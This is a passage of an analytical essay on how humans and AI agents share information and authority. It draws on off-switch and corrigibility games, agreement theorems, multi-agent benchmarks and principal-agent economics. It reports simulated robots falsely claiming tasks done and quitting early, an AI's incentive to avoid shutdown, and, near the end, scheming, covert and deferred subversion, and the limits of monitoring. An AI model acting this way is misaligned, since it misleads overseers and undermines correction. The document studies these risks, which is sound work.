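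A short agreement beforehand would help here. If the assistant says it will ask only about type A code, she can approve in situations 1 and 2 and restore the payoff of 1/2. If it instead reported the type each time, they could also run type B code in situation 1 and raise the payoff to 2/3. Both remedies require her to use what the assistant tells her.

### What deference costs

Raising the payoff and preserving deference are different goals, and in the File Deletion Game we can calculate how much deference lowers the payoff. If neither side can communicate, having the assistant always wait for the user lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1. If the assistant can report the type of code, always waiting doesn't lower the payoff, because the user can then decide correctly every time. In the three-version game, always waiting lowers the payoff by 1/6 once the user knows her full version number, but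 doesn't lower it if the assistant can report the type. A full report from the agent therefore allows it to defer without lowering the payoff, though it doesn't force the agent to defer.

Garber and colleagues argue that it can make sense to accept a lower payoff in return for deference. The payoff is supposed to measure what the user wants, but it may leave out part of that, since most formal payoff functions can't express everything people care about. Carey raised a related worry about the original off-switch game, that its assurances depend on the designers having given the robot the right initial beliefs and the right reward. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes this argument and says we should also study systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module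 works properly.

Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game wrongly believes that modern code works on both versions, so its table has +5 where the true value is −5. If the user tells it her version and lets it decide, it crashes every version 1.0 computer for which it has modern code, and the average payoff is (3 − 5 + 0 + 5)/4 = 3/4. If it instead tells her the type of code and lets her decide, the average payoff is still 2. Letting the user decide protects her from the assistant's errors, but the results would be reversed if she were the one who thought modern code was safe everywhere.

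This is a reason for the parties to discuss the plan as well as the facts. If they told each other only "1.0" and "modern", the mistaken belief would remain. If the assistant wrote down its plan to run modern code on version 1.0, a user who knew about the crashes could correct it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes building an AI that defers to the human however much usefulness it loses by doing so. The AI has five aims, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and being useful. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can make up for failing to wait. The AI therefore waits regardless of what it and the human each know, and the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can't occur. In the File Deletion Game, it would also have a reason to name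 the type of code truthfully, since this makes it more useful without violating a higher aim.

But deference alone does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that a system can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average, and that a system can do good on average while violating them. Nayebi also shows that the proposed design does no harm on average if switching it off does no harm on average and the human stops an action whenever her evidence suggests that stopping is better. A driverless car built this way would also wait for the toddler's decision, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

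A designer could also try to make a robot more deferential by making it less certain about what people want than the evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point made the robot less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What the games assume

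Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, free consultation, a user who chooses correctly given what she knows, and a common payoff. Each assumption affects who should decide.

A game with only one decision leaves out the future. If the user switches off an assistant today, it can't help her tomorrow, so over a longer period it may have a further reason to avoid being switched off. Overman and Bayati describe a multi-step game that includes the off-switch game as a special case. In their game, the AI's willingness to ask comes from rewards it has learned and can vary with the circumstances.

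If consulting the user lowers the payoff, always deferring to her can again be worse than sometimes acting alone, even when the assistant can report everything. Suppose each decision she makes in the File Deletion Game lowers the payoff by *c*. An assistant that names the type of code and always waits earns 2 − *c*. One that runs legacy code without asking and waits with modern code earns 7/4 − *c*/2, so asking less often is better once *c* exceeds 1/2.

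A user's mistakes matter more when the assistant already has good reason to think its action is safe. This was true of the robot in the first example, so asking the user was worthwhile only if her error rate stayed below 18 percent. With modern code, the assistant has no idea whether running it would help, so asking is worthwhile as long as the user is right more than half the time.

The results about communication depend most on the common payoff. Garber and colleagues model the messages as cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not itself change the payoff or commit anyone to anything. The user can rely on the word "modern" only because the assistant shares her payoff and so has no motive to mislead her.

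## How much exchange agreement takes, and when agreement is wrong

Even honest parties with a common payoff may need to talk for a long time to agree. One word was enough in the File Deletion Game, but a manager and a coding agent often start with different estimates of, say, the chance that the customer will renew its contract, and with different reasons for those estimates. Mathematicians have worked out how many messages such a pair needs before their estimates match. The pair can reach the same estimate, however, without having shared what they know.

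### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability, and so can't "agree to disagree", if they meet three conditions. Both must be Bayesians, meaning that they assign a probability to every possible state of the world and update it by the rules of probability as they learn. They must have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything private. And their current estimates must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

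The theorem works because an estimate is itself evidence. Suppose the customer's renewal depends on two facts, each with a 50% chance of being favourable. The manager knows whether the customer still has its budget, and the agent knows whether the customer's old records will import cleanly. The chance of renewal is 0 if neither fact is favourable, 1/3 if only the import is, 2/3 if only the budget is, and 1 if both are.

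Suppose the budget is safe and the import works. The manager doesn't know whether the import works, so she averages 2/3 and 1 and estimates 5/6. The agent doesn't know whether the budget is safe, so it averages 1/3 and 1 and estimates 2/3. They share only their estimates, without mentioning the budget or the import. When she announces 5/6, the agent infers that the budget is safe, because she would otherwise have said 1/6, and it raises its own estimate to 1. When it announces 1, she infers that the import works and raises hers to 1 as well.

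The formula behind this example comes from *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005), which uses it to show that both sides sometimes have to speak. If the manager tells the agent everything she knows and hears nothing back, their estimates stay 1/6 apart. A full report from one side can be enough for a decision, but each may need to hear from the other before they agree on an estimate.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. Their limit on the length of the exchange depended on that number, which can double with each additional yes-or-no fact, so twenty such facts can allow more than a million states.

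### How many messages it takes

Aaronson asked instead for approximate agreement, meaning that two estimates between 0 and 1 differ by no more than *ε*, except with a probability of at most *δ*. He proved that if the parties take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(*δε*²) messages. They need at most 64 messages to come within 0.25 of each other three times out of four, and at most 1,000 to come within 0.1 nine times out of ten. The limit doesn't depend on how much either party knows, so it is the same for an agent that has read ten files as for one that has read ten thousand.

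The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate across all the ways the facts could have turned out. When a party learns something, its estimate rises in some cases and falls in others. The average estimate stays the same, but the average square rises by the average squared change. In the renewal example, the manager's first estimate is either 1/6 or 5/6, so its average square is 13/36. After she announces it, the agent's estimate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with an average square of 14/36. The increase of 1/36 is the square of the 1/6 gap now between their estimates.

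While the two differ by more than *ε* at least a fraction *δ* of the time, each message raises this average by more than *δε*². The average cannot exceed 1, so they can disagree that much for at most 1/(*δε*²) messages.

An exact number could carry a great deal of information in its decimals, which would make the limit less impressive. Aaronson therefore also tried messages of two bits, which report only whether the sender's estimate is above, below or close to the estimate of an outsider who had heard the whole conversation. The number of messages depends on *ε* and *δ* in the same way, though the proven limit is 3,072 times higher. (He made no attempt to reduce that factor.)

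Two parties can sometimes agree much faster by sharing what they know than by announcing the estimates they draw from it. Aaronson constructed cases in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/*ε*² messages, while a single message from each side is enough if it contains some of the underlying facts, partly scrambled at random.

To reach agreement this way, parties with 10,000 bits of relevant knowledge would each have to hold probabilities for 2 to the power of 10,000 states. Aaronson described how reasoners with limited computing power could imitate ideal ones, but the time required grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶), and he called the procedure impractical. The theorem also concerns only whether the two agree with each other, so they can agree on something false if their common prior is wrong.

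### Agreement between imperfect reasoners

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of ideal rationality and a common prior with a requirement on each party's track record. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model consider new cases each day. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but she notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model makes a prediction, the doctor responds with her own, and they take turns until their predictions are within *ε* of each other. They then learn the patient's outcome.

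A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Collina and colleagues require this separately for each round of the conversation and for each response the other party has just given. For example, on days when the doctor says 40 percent and the model then predicts 60 percent in the third round, the event should happen 60 percent of the time. Meeting this condition doesn't require knowledge of why the other party gave its number. The paper also gives an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition.

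If both parties meet this condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds on all but a fraction *δ* of the days, which is the same limit as Aaronson's. The limit is different if they have to agree on *d* numbers at once, or only on which action to take.

| What the two must agree on | Most rounds needed | With *ε* = *δ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 1/(*ε*²*δ*) | 1,000 |
| 20 numbers | 20/(*ε*²*δ*) | 20,000 |
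| The best action | 1/(*εδ*) | 100 |

In the last case, each party names the action it thinks best, and they stop when each considers the other's choice within *ε* of the best available. The number of rounds doesn't depend on how many numbers the choice is based on. On days when the two agree in time, their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first predictions, and the gains are larger in longer conversations. With *n* parties, the limit for one number rises to 2*n*/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds.

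A busy manager couldn't go through a thousand rounds, but these are worst-case limits, and real conversations may end much sooner. The result about actions is encouraging for joint planning, because a manager and an agent have to agree on what to do but can leave many other differences unresolved. The guarantee's need for repetition is a bigger obstacle. A doctor sees many patients and learns how they fared, while a manager may commission only one contact manager. For a single conversation, the guarantee again requires Bayesians with a common prior. Calibration is also a problem, because software can adjust a model until it is calibrated but can't adjust the doctor that way.

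### More objectives and more parties

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers *N* parties, some human and some AI, who must agree about *M* objectives. Each party starts with its own prior. At the end, every pair must be within *ε* of each other on every objective, with high probability.

Nayebi proves that in some cases the parties must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to *MN*² log(1/*ε*), where *M* is the number of objectives, *N* is the number of parties and *ε* is the precision required. This holds even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and going from two parties to ten multiplies it by 25. The minimum grows more slowly with precision, and tightening *ε* from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

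There is also an upper limit. Perfect reasoners can always agree after a number of messages of the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²),

where *D* is the number of situations that can arise in a task. The first term is the price of starting with different priors, since in Nayebi's procedure the parties talk until they have a common prior and only then settle their estimates. With 20 yes-or-no facts, *D* is about a million. For one class of procedures, in which a single bit can change the likelihoods only by a limited factor, Nayebi proves that the cost really does grow with *D*, multiplied by how far apart the priors were.

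The upper limits are far higher for parties with realistic computing power. For two parties with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances of one half, the number of steps that guarantees agreement exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That is only an upper limit for one procedure, so agreement may not take that long. Nayebi also shows that parties who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling can easily miss a difference that concerns only a rare situation, which worries me mainly as a description of ordinary projects. If their priors differ by one part in a million, they need on the order of a million samples.

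Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" in an AI system, and that designers should agree on a few objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes are dangerous. The first limit is less discouraging for a single project, because the minimum exchange becomes exponential only if the number of objectives does, and a manager planning a contact-management app may have six. Rare situations matter more to her, because two parties can easily forget to discuss a login flaw that appears only under heavy use, like the one in Tong's example.

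### Agreeing without sharing anything

Two people each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Somebody asks them how likely the coins are to match. Both say one half, because whichever side a person sees, the other coin will match it half the time. They agree at once, but neither learns anything from the other's answer, since each could have predicted it. If each had named the side that came up, both would have known whether the coins matched.

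This example satisfies every condition of Aumann's theorem. The calibrated doctor and model would also stop at one half, because the coins match on half of all days and that answer is therefore perfectly calibrated. A conversation this short doesn't make their answers more accurate.

The same thing can happen in a project. Suppose the manager knows whether the contract requires the customer's data to stay in Europe or in the United States, and the agent knows which of the two the new server is in. All four combinations are equally likely. Moving the data to the server is worth +1 if the places match and −2 if they don't. Each party puts the chance of a match at one half, which makes moving the data worth −0.5 on average, so they agree not to move it and get 0. If either told the other what they know, they could move the data only when the contract allowed it, and would average +0.5.

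Agreement does pool what the parties know under some conditions. One is that their information consists of substitutes, which roughly means that each party's information is worth less to somebody who already has the other's, as with two thermometers in the same room. The coins are the opposite, because each is worthless without the other. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives conditions for learning programs under which agreement combines the parties' information. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines parties who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. It finds that without such conditions, the value of what they agree on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

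Like the coins, strategic context and execution detail often matter only in combination. Neither the ban on storing birthdays nor the customer's wish to have them stored would cause trouble without the other. A manager and an agent who compare only their overall confidence in a plan could therefore miss the facts that joint planning is supposed to bring together.

### Hidden profiles

People often fail to pool what they know even when they can say anything they like. Garold Stasser and William Titus reported in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what every member knows and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everybody has favour a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

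Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a test called HiddenBench from 65 such tasks and gave it to groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

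- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream will release water in a minute;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which is still reachable by its driveway. Most of these facts mean little alone, as with the coins. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

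Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent in groups and 98 percent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people, who were right 12.5 percent of the time before discussion, 38.5 percent after it, and 60.4 percent with all the facts. On the same three tasks, agents running GPT-4.1 scored 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 percent.

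More rounds of discussion didn't solve the problem. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds, and its accuracy fell to 13.3 percent after 20. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent.

In the next test, which covered 18 tasks, the researchers automatically added all of each agent's information to its first message instead of leaving the agent to decide what to mention. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they had failed earlier because they didn't share the facts or ask for them.

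A short procedure worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. This raised accuracy to 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and 72.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the agents were not told that their information differed. Assigning one agent in a group of four to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks, to 49.2 percent, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

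These results support the claim that exchange can supply the missing knowledge if something prompts the parties to bring it up. The size of the gains is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55 percent on the full benchmark, far above its 17.3 percent on the 18 tasks, so the procedure would probably raise scores less across all 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that its agents rarely solved before discussion. The scores therefore don't measure how often ordinary groups fail, and newer models may do better.

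Unlike these groups, a principal and an agent usually know that the other has different information, which helped GPT-4.1 somewhat. But they may also have much more to share. Each agent in HiddenBench had only a handful of facts and could easily post them all, while a coding agent that has read 300 files has to choose what to pass on.

Later projects focus on that choice. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 tasks to test an instruction that asks each agent to consider what the others may know or lack. *Consilience* (2026) controls the discussion step by step, deciding when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop.

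### Robots that talk while they work

The agents in HiddenBench only talk and vote. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, studied agents that also have to act. They placed two simulated robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, in a house and gave them chores such as moving objects between rooms. A language model controlled each robot. The robots started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of what it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on.

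Some pairs could not send messages. Others could, but each message used a turn in which the robot could have acted. A third group could attach messages to their actions without using an extra turn. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged messages. These are the results for the main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

| Condition | Tasks fully completed | Average share of task completed | Joint decisions where both chose the same action | Messages per task |
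|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.76 |
| Messages cost a turn, more encouragement | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.18 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.35 |
| Free messages, more encouragement | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.15 |

Talking almost eliminated duplicated work, and yet the robots completed fewer tasks. Two other models showed the same pattern when messages cost a turn. The success rate fell by about 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The exact figures need some caution. The paper gives the number of tasks as 100 in one place and 80 in another, but neither fits the success rates, since 70.6 percent of 80 is 56.5 tasks. (All five rates would fit 51 tasks.)

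To find out why talking made the robots do worse, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured how much the robots' beliefs about the house overlapped. They counted a robot as believing in every object it had seen or its partner had mentioned. When sending a message used up a turn, 66 percent of the objects the robots mentioned were ones neither had seen, and only 12 percent were ones the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. Compared with what the robots had observed directly, messages reduced the overlap by about 15 points when the objects neither had seen were included, but increased it by 19 points when they were excluded.

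The researchers blame invented objects for the lower success rate, which is plausible, but they didn't test a condition without them. Their category of unseen objects also includes things that a robot expected to find, and some messages in their most successful example mention such things. Some pairs also failed because they stopped too early. In the logs, one robot reports that a stage is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop with the work unfinished. Silent pairs given the same tasks went on to finish the remaining steps.

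### A true report and a false one

Two episodes from the study show how much depends on what the robots agree about. In the first, they had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. A silent pair completed a third of the task, while a pair that had to use a turn to send a message completed all of it. In the pair that talked, the four-legged robot said it would place the pineapple first and asked the humanoid to wait. The humanoid repeated this back. The four-legged robot then reported which counter the pineapple was on and gave the exact action needed to put the food beside it. Once both toys were in place, it told the humanoid to go on to the shelves.

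In the second episode, the robots had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. A silent pair completed 83 percent of this task. A pair that could message freely exchanged 34 messages and completed none of it.

At the first step, the four-legged robot announced that it had moved the kettle to the entryway, which was false. The humanoid reported, correctly, that it couldn't find the kettle in the kitchen. One step later the humanoid accepted the false claim and moved on to the lamp. The first robot then admitted that it couldn't move the kettle because it didn't know where it was, and the humanoid "corrected" it by saying that this stage was already complete. After failing to find the lamp and the backpack, they agreed to skip both. The humanoid finally reported that it had fetched the kettle from the entryway and was placing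 it on the chair. (The paper adds that the simulation contained no kettle at any point, which is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's 83 percent.)

The two episodes involved different tasks and different rules for messages, and the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show which difference mattered. The robots ended up agreeing in both. In the second, each robot had at some point reported the truth about the kettle, but the other's confirmation replaced it with the false version.

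The overlap measure couldn't have detected this, because it records which objects the robots know about, not what has happened to them. Moorman and colleagues' measure of how well two parties predict each other has a similar gap, and so does model reconciliation when the explanation is wrong. The researchers could tell the second pair had failed only because they compared the robots' reports with the state of the simulated house.

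## When the agent's interests differ from the principal's

The robot that announced it had moved the kettle gained nothing from the mistake because it and its partner were working toward the same result, but other agents do gain from false reports. A consultant who charges by the week may overstate how long a job will take, and an AI agent may make its work look better than it is if training rewarded appearances. When the principal and agent don't share the same goal, she has to consider why the agent would want her to believe its report.

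### How much a biased agent can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty and a receiver whose action then affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a manager must decide how long to hire a consultant to clean up a company's old records. The right length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 year. The consultant has inspected the records and knows the right length, but the manager doesn't. Her loss is the square of the difference between the length she chooses and the right length. The consultant wants 0.1 year more than the right length, so his loss is the square of the difference between the length she chooses and the length he wants.

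The agent can't credibly give the principal an exact figure. If she took his word for it, he would say 0.5 when the right length was 0.4. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.6, and so on.

He can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If he says "below", she hires him for 0.15 of a year, the middle of that range. If he says "above", she hires him for 0.65. A consultant who knows that the right length is 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he tells the truth. One who knows it is 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he does too. If the right length is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65.

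A cutoff at 0.5 would not work, because the principal would then hire the consultant for either 0.25 or 0.75. A consultant who knew that the right length was 0.45 would want 0.55, so he would claim that the right length was above 0.5. To remove this temptation, the lower range has to be narrower than the upper one. An agent who always wants a little more therefore gives the most information when he asks for little.

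In this example, if the consultant's bias is *b*, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the year available, so he can use at most two. With a bias of 0.01, he could use up to seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing he says is informative.

| Arrangement | Manager's average loss | Consultant's average loss |
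|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The consultant decides | 0.010 | 0 |
| The consultant can prove the right length | 0 | 0.010 |

The consultant also loses because the principal can't trust him. He would lose less if he could commit to telling the exact truth, even though she would then never give him the extra 0.1 year.

Communication can also fail completely. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and then she is right to ignore him. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties would prefer the arrangement with the most ranges if they chose before the sender learned the truth. They also show that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to the paper, found errors in the proof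 that such arrangements exist, but they confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof.)

The same reasoning applies to a principal who distorts the strategic context. A manager who wants the work early may say the customer's deadline is in March when it is in May. If the agent expects this, it will discount her deadlines, including the real ones.

### Handing over the decision

The manager in the example does better to let the consultant choose the length than to ask his advice. She always pays for 0.1 year too much, but she benefits from everything he knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

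In the example, delegation is better for her if the consultant's bias is less than about 0.29. Above that, she does better to ignore him and choose half a year. The threshold is lower when she knows more. If she already knew that the right length was between 0.4 and 0.6, her average loss would be only 0.003 if she chose 0.5 herself, compared with 0.010 if she delegated.

Dessein finds that a principal who delegates a decision is typically worse off keeping a veto than giving it up, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose, for example, that the manager lets the consultant propose a length but can refuse to hire him, which means a length of 0. If he always proposed what he wanted, she could infer from a proposal of 0.15 that the right length was 0.05. She would refuse, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. He therefore has a reason to ask for more, which gives her a reason to distrust slightly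 larger requests too.

In one stable outcome, he gets no work when the right length is below 0.1 and asks for 0.4 when it is between 0.1 and 0.3. Above that, he asks for what he wants. Her average loss is 0.016, which is worse than the 0.010 she would lose without the veto. (Other outcomes are possible, and some cost her less.)

If a principal can reject an agent's plans, the agent may learn to write plans that she will accept, and these may be less informative about the work.

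Many approval decisions are simpler because the principal only has to say yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, find that in such decisions, if the agent's bias is small, an uninformed principal who relies on an informed agent's advice gets the same result as if she had delegated to him. Suppose a project is worth anything from −3 to +1 to her with equal probability, and the agent gets the same value plus a private gain of 0.5 if it goes ahead. He recommends it whenever its value to her is above −0.5. The recommended projects are worth 0.25 to her on average, so she approves them all. If his private gain were 1.5, the recommended projects would be worth −0.25 to her on average, and she would do better to reject them all.

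A manager who approves plans she can't evaluate is in effect letting the agent decide. That may be her best option if the agent's aims are close to hers.

Delegation has its own limits. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, point out that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. An agent who expects to be overruled may act as if the principal still had a veto. Dessein identifies cases where the principal does best to delegate to an intermediary instead. The principal can also share control with the agent. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that giving the agent control of one of two complementary activities can improve communication enough to make up for the principal's loss of control, but that sharing control makes communication worse if the activities are substitutes.

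### The right to decide and actual control

A manager who approves everything her agent proposes still has the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority, and they call effective control over decisions real authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first, some of which would do serious harm. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she chooses her favourite. If only the agent learns this, he recommends his own favourite. The principal approves it, because it is worth something to her on average and choosing blindly could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority, although she could overrule him.

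Let *E* be the chance that she becomes informed and *e* the chance that he does. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth a share *α* of that on average. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent has less reason to investigate if she is likely to overrule him. Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.9, and his chance of becoming informed equals the chance that she stays uninformed. If she becomes informed 20 percent of the time, the average result is 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 90 = 77.6. If she studies harder and becomes informed 50 percent of the time, it falls to 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 90 = 72.5. She would have to become informed about 69 percent of the time to get back to 77.6, even without counting the time she spends studying.

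Checking an agent more closely can make the result worse when his job includes finding out what is worth doing. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement. In those cases, closer checking improves the agent's behaviour.

The model also shows when an agent will help the principal understand the task. Suppose he has information that would make her own investigation easier. He gains from sharing it if her favourite project is worth more to him than his own chance of finding and getting the project he prefers. If her favourite gives him half the benefit of his own, and he has an 80 percent chance of finding his own, he does better to keep her uninformed. An agent who already has the right to decide doesn't have this worry. He uses her ideas only when he has found nothing himself, so he never loses by helping her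 learn. (If sharing takes effort, he may still not bother.)

Joint planning is harder to defend when the agent's interests differ sharply from the principal's. It is meant to give the principal enough knowledge to make good decisions, but her power to make them gives the agent a reason to withhold that knowledge.

Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent, because the principal has no time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once they receive it. Joint planning before the work starts would give them more influence but take more of their time.

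*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers formally approve every decision. The system's supplier also influences its recommendations through training, which customers can't change. In Park's experiments, this kind of training made an open model, Llama, much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Some of that rigidity may be desirable, since the same training is supposed to stop harmful recommendations. But a manager who asks such a system for a plan may get one that reflects the supplier's priorities without knowing it.

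### Paying for an honest target

A principal can also keep the decision and try to reward the agent for honesty. Weitzman (1976) explains in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* that a manager paid under a standard piecework system tries to convince his superiors that his factory can produce little, so that they give him an easier target. A Soviet reform tried to correct this by making the manager's bonus depend on the target as well as on how well he fulfilled it.

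The planners first propose a target *T*₀ and a bonus *B*₀. The manager replies with his own target *T*, and the factory later produces *y*. His bonus is

*B*₀ + *β*(*T* − *T*₀) + *α*(*y* − *T*) if he meets his target, and

*B*₀ + *β*(*T* − *T*₀) − *γ*(*T* − *y*) if he falls short.

The three rates must satisfy 0 < *α* < *β* < *γ*. He earns *β* for each unit he promises and delivers, but only *α* for each unit he delivers without having promised it. Each unit he promises but doesn't deliver costs him more than he gained by promising it.

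Suppose the planners propose a target of 100 units and a bonus of 1,000 roubles. The rates are 5 roubles for *α*, 10 for *β* and 20 for *γ*. The manager knows that his factory can produce 120 units.

| Manager's target | Output | Bonus in roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 1,000 + 0 + 100 = 1,100 |
| 110 | 120 | 1,000 + 100 + 50 = 1,150 |
| 120 | 120 | 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 |
| 130 | 120 | 1,000 + 300 − 200 = 1,100 |
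| 140 | 120 | 1,000 + 400 − 400 = 1,000 |

The manager earns the largest bonus by setting an honest target. He also has a reason to keep producing after setting it, because each extra unit raises his bonus. If he isn't sure how much the factory can produce, his best target is one he expects to miss with probability (*β* − *α*)/(*γ* − *α*), which is one in three here. The planners can take this into account when they read his target.

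The scheme breaks down if good results lead to a harder target the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose the planners always propose last year's output as the new target, while the proposed bonus stays at 1,000. Producing 120 units instead of 100 takes extra effort that the manager values at 80 roubles a year. Over three years, he can expect the following totals, net of that effort.

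| Manager's strategy | Proposed target stays at 100 | Proposed target follows last year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and produce 120 every year | 3,360 | 2,960 |
| Promise and produce 100 every year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Promise and produce 100 for two years, then 120 | 3,120 | 3,120 |

A manager earns the most by reporting honestly what his factory can produce, as long as the target stays fixed. If the target instead follows last year's output, honesty earns him the least, and he should hide the factory's capacity until the final year. The formula is the same in both cases, but with a moving target, an honest answer helps him once and then counts against him when later targets are set.

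The planners could fix this by promising not to use what they learn, but the manager may reasonably doubt that they will keep the promise after discovering that the factory can produce 120 units. Aghion and Tirole note that economists who study the ratchet effect also find that being well informed can hurt a principal.

Some people report honestly, or partly honestly, even when padding their figures would earn them money, so models of pure self-interest overstate how much they lie. Accounting researchers study this in participative budgeting, where subordinates help set their own budgets. In a typical experiment, participants playing managers report their costs to a head office that doesn't know the true costs, and they keep any amount they overstate. We can't assume that an AI agent will show the same restraint as some of these participants, because its honesty depends on how developers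 trained it.

### Scheming as an agency problem

AI safety researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system covertly pursues goals its principals didn't intend. Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping relevant information to advance such a goal, and argue that it is an ordinary agency problem. They say scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an agent has a conflicting goal, private information and some awareness of when people are watching.

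An agent whose interests differ from the principal's may already be acting against the principal's wishes and concealing it, which is hidden action. Or it may behave well for now so that the principal trusts it and gives it more freedom, which it will later use against the principal's wishes. This is hidden information about the agent's type, as when a seller conceals that a used car is defective. AI researchers call the first "covert subversion" and the second "deferred subversion," but Rauba and colleagues consider both terms unnecessary.

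The two forms call for different remedies. Better monitoring can expose an agent that is misbehaving now, but it reveals little about one that is waiting to misbehave. To detect a waiting agent, the principal needs tests that it would answer differently from an agent that shares the principal's interests. Joint planning is a poor test of this kind because an agent that wants to earn trust has a strong incentive to plan helpfully.

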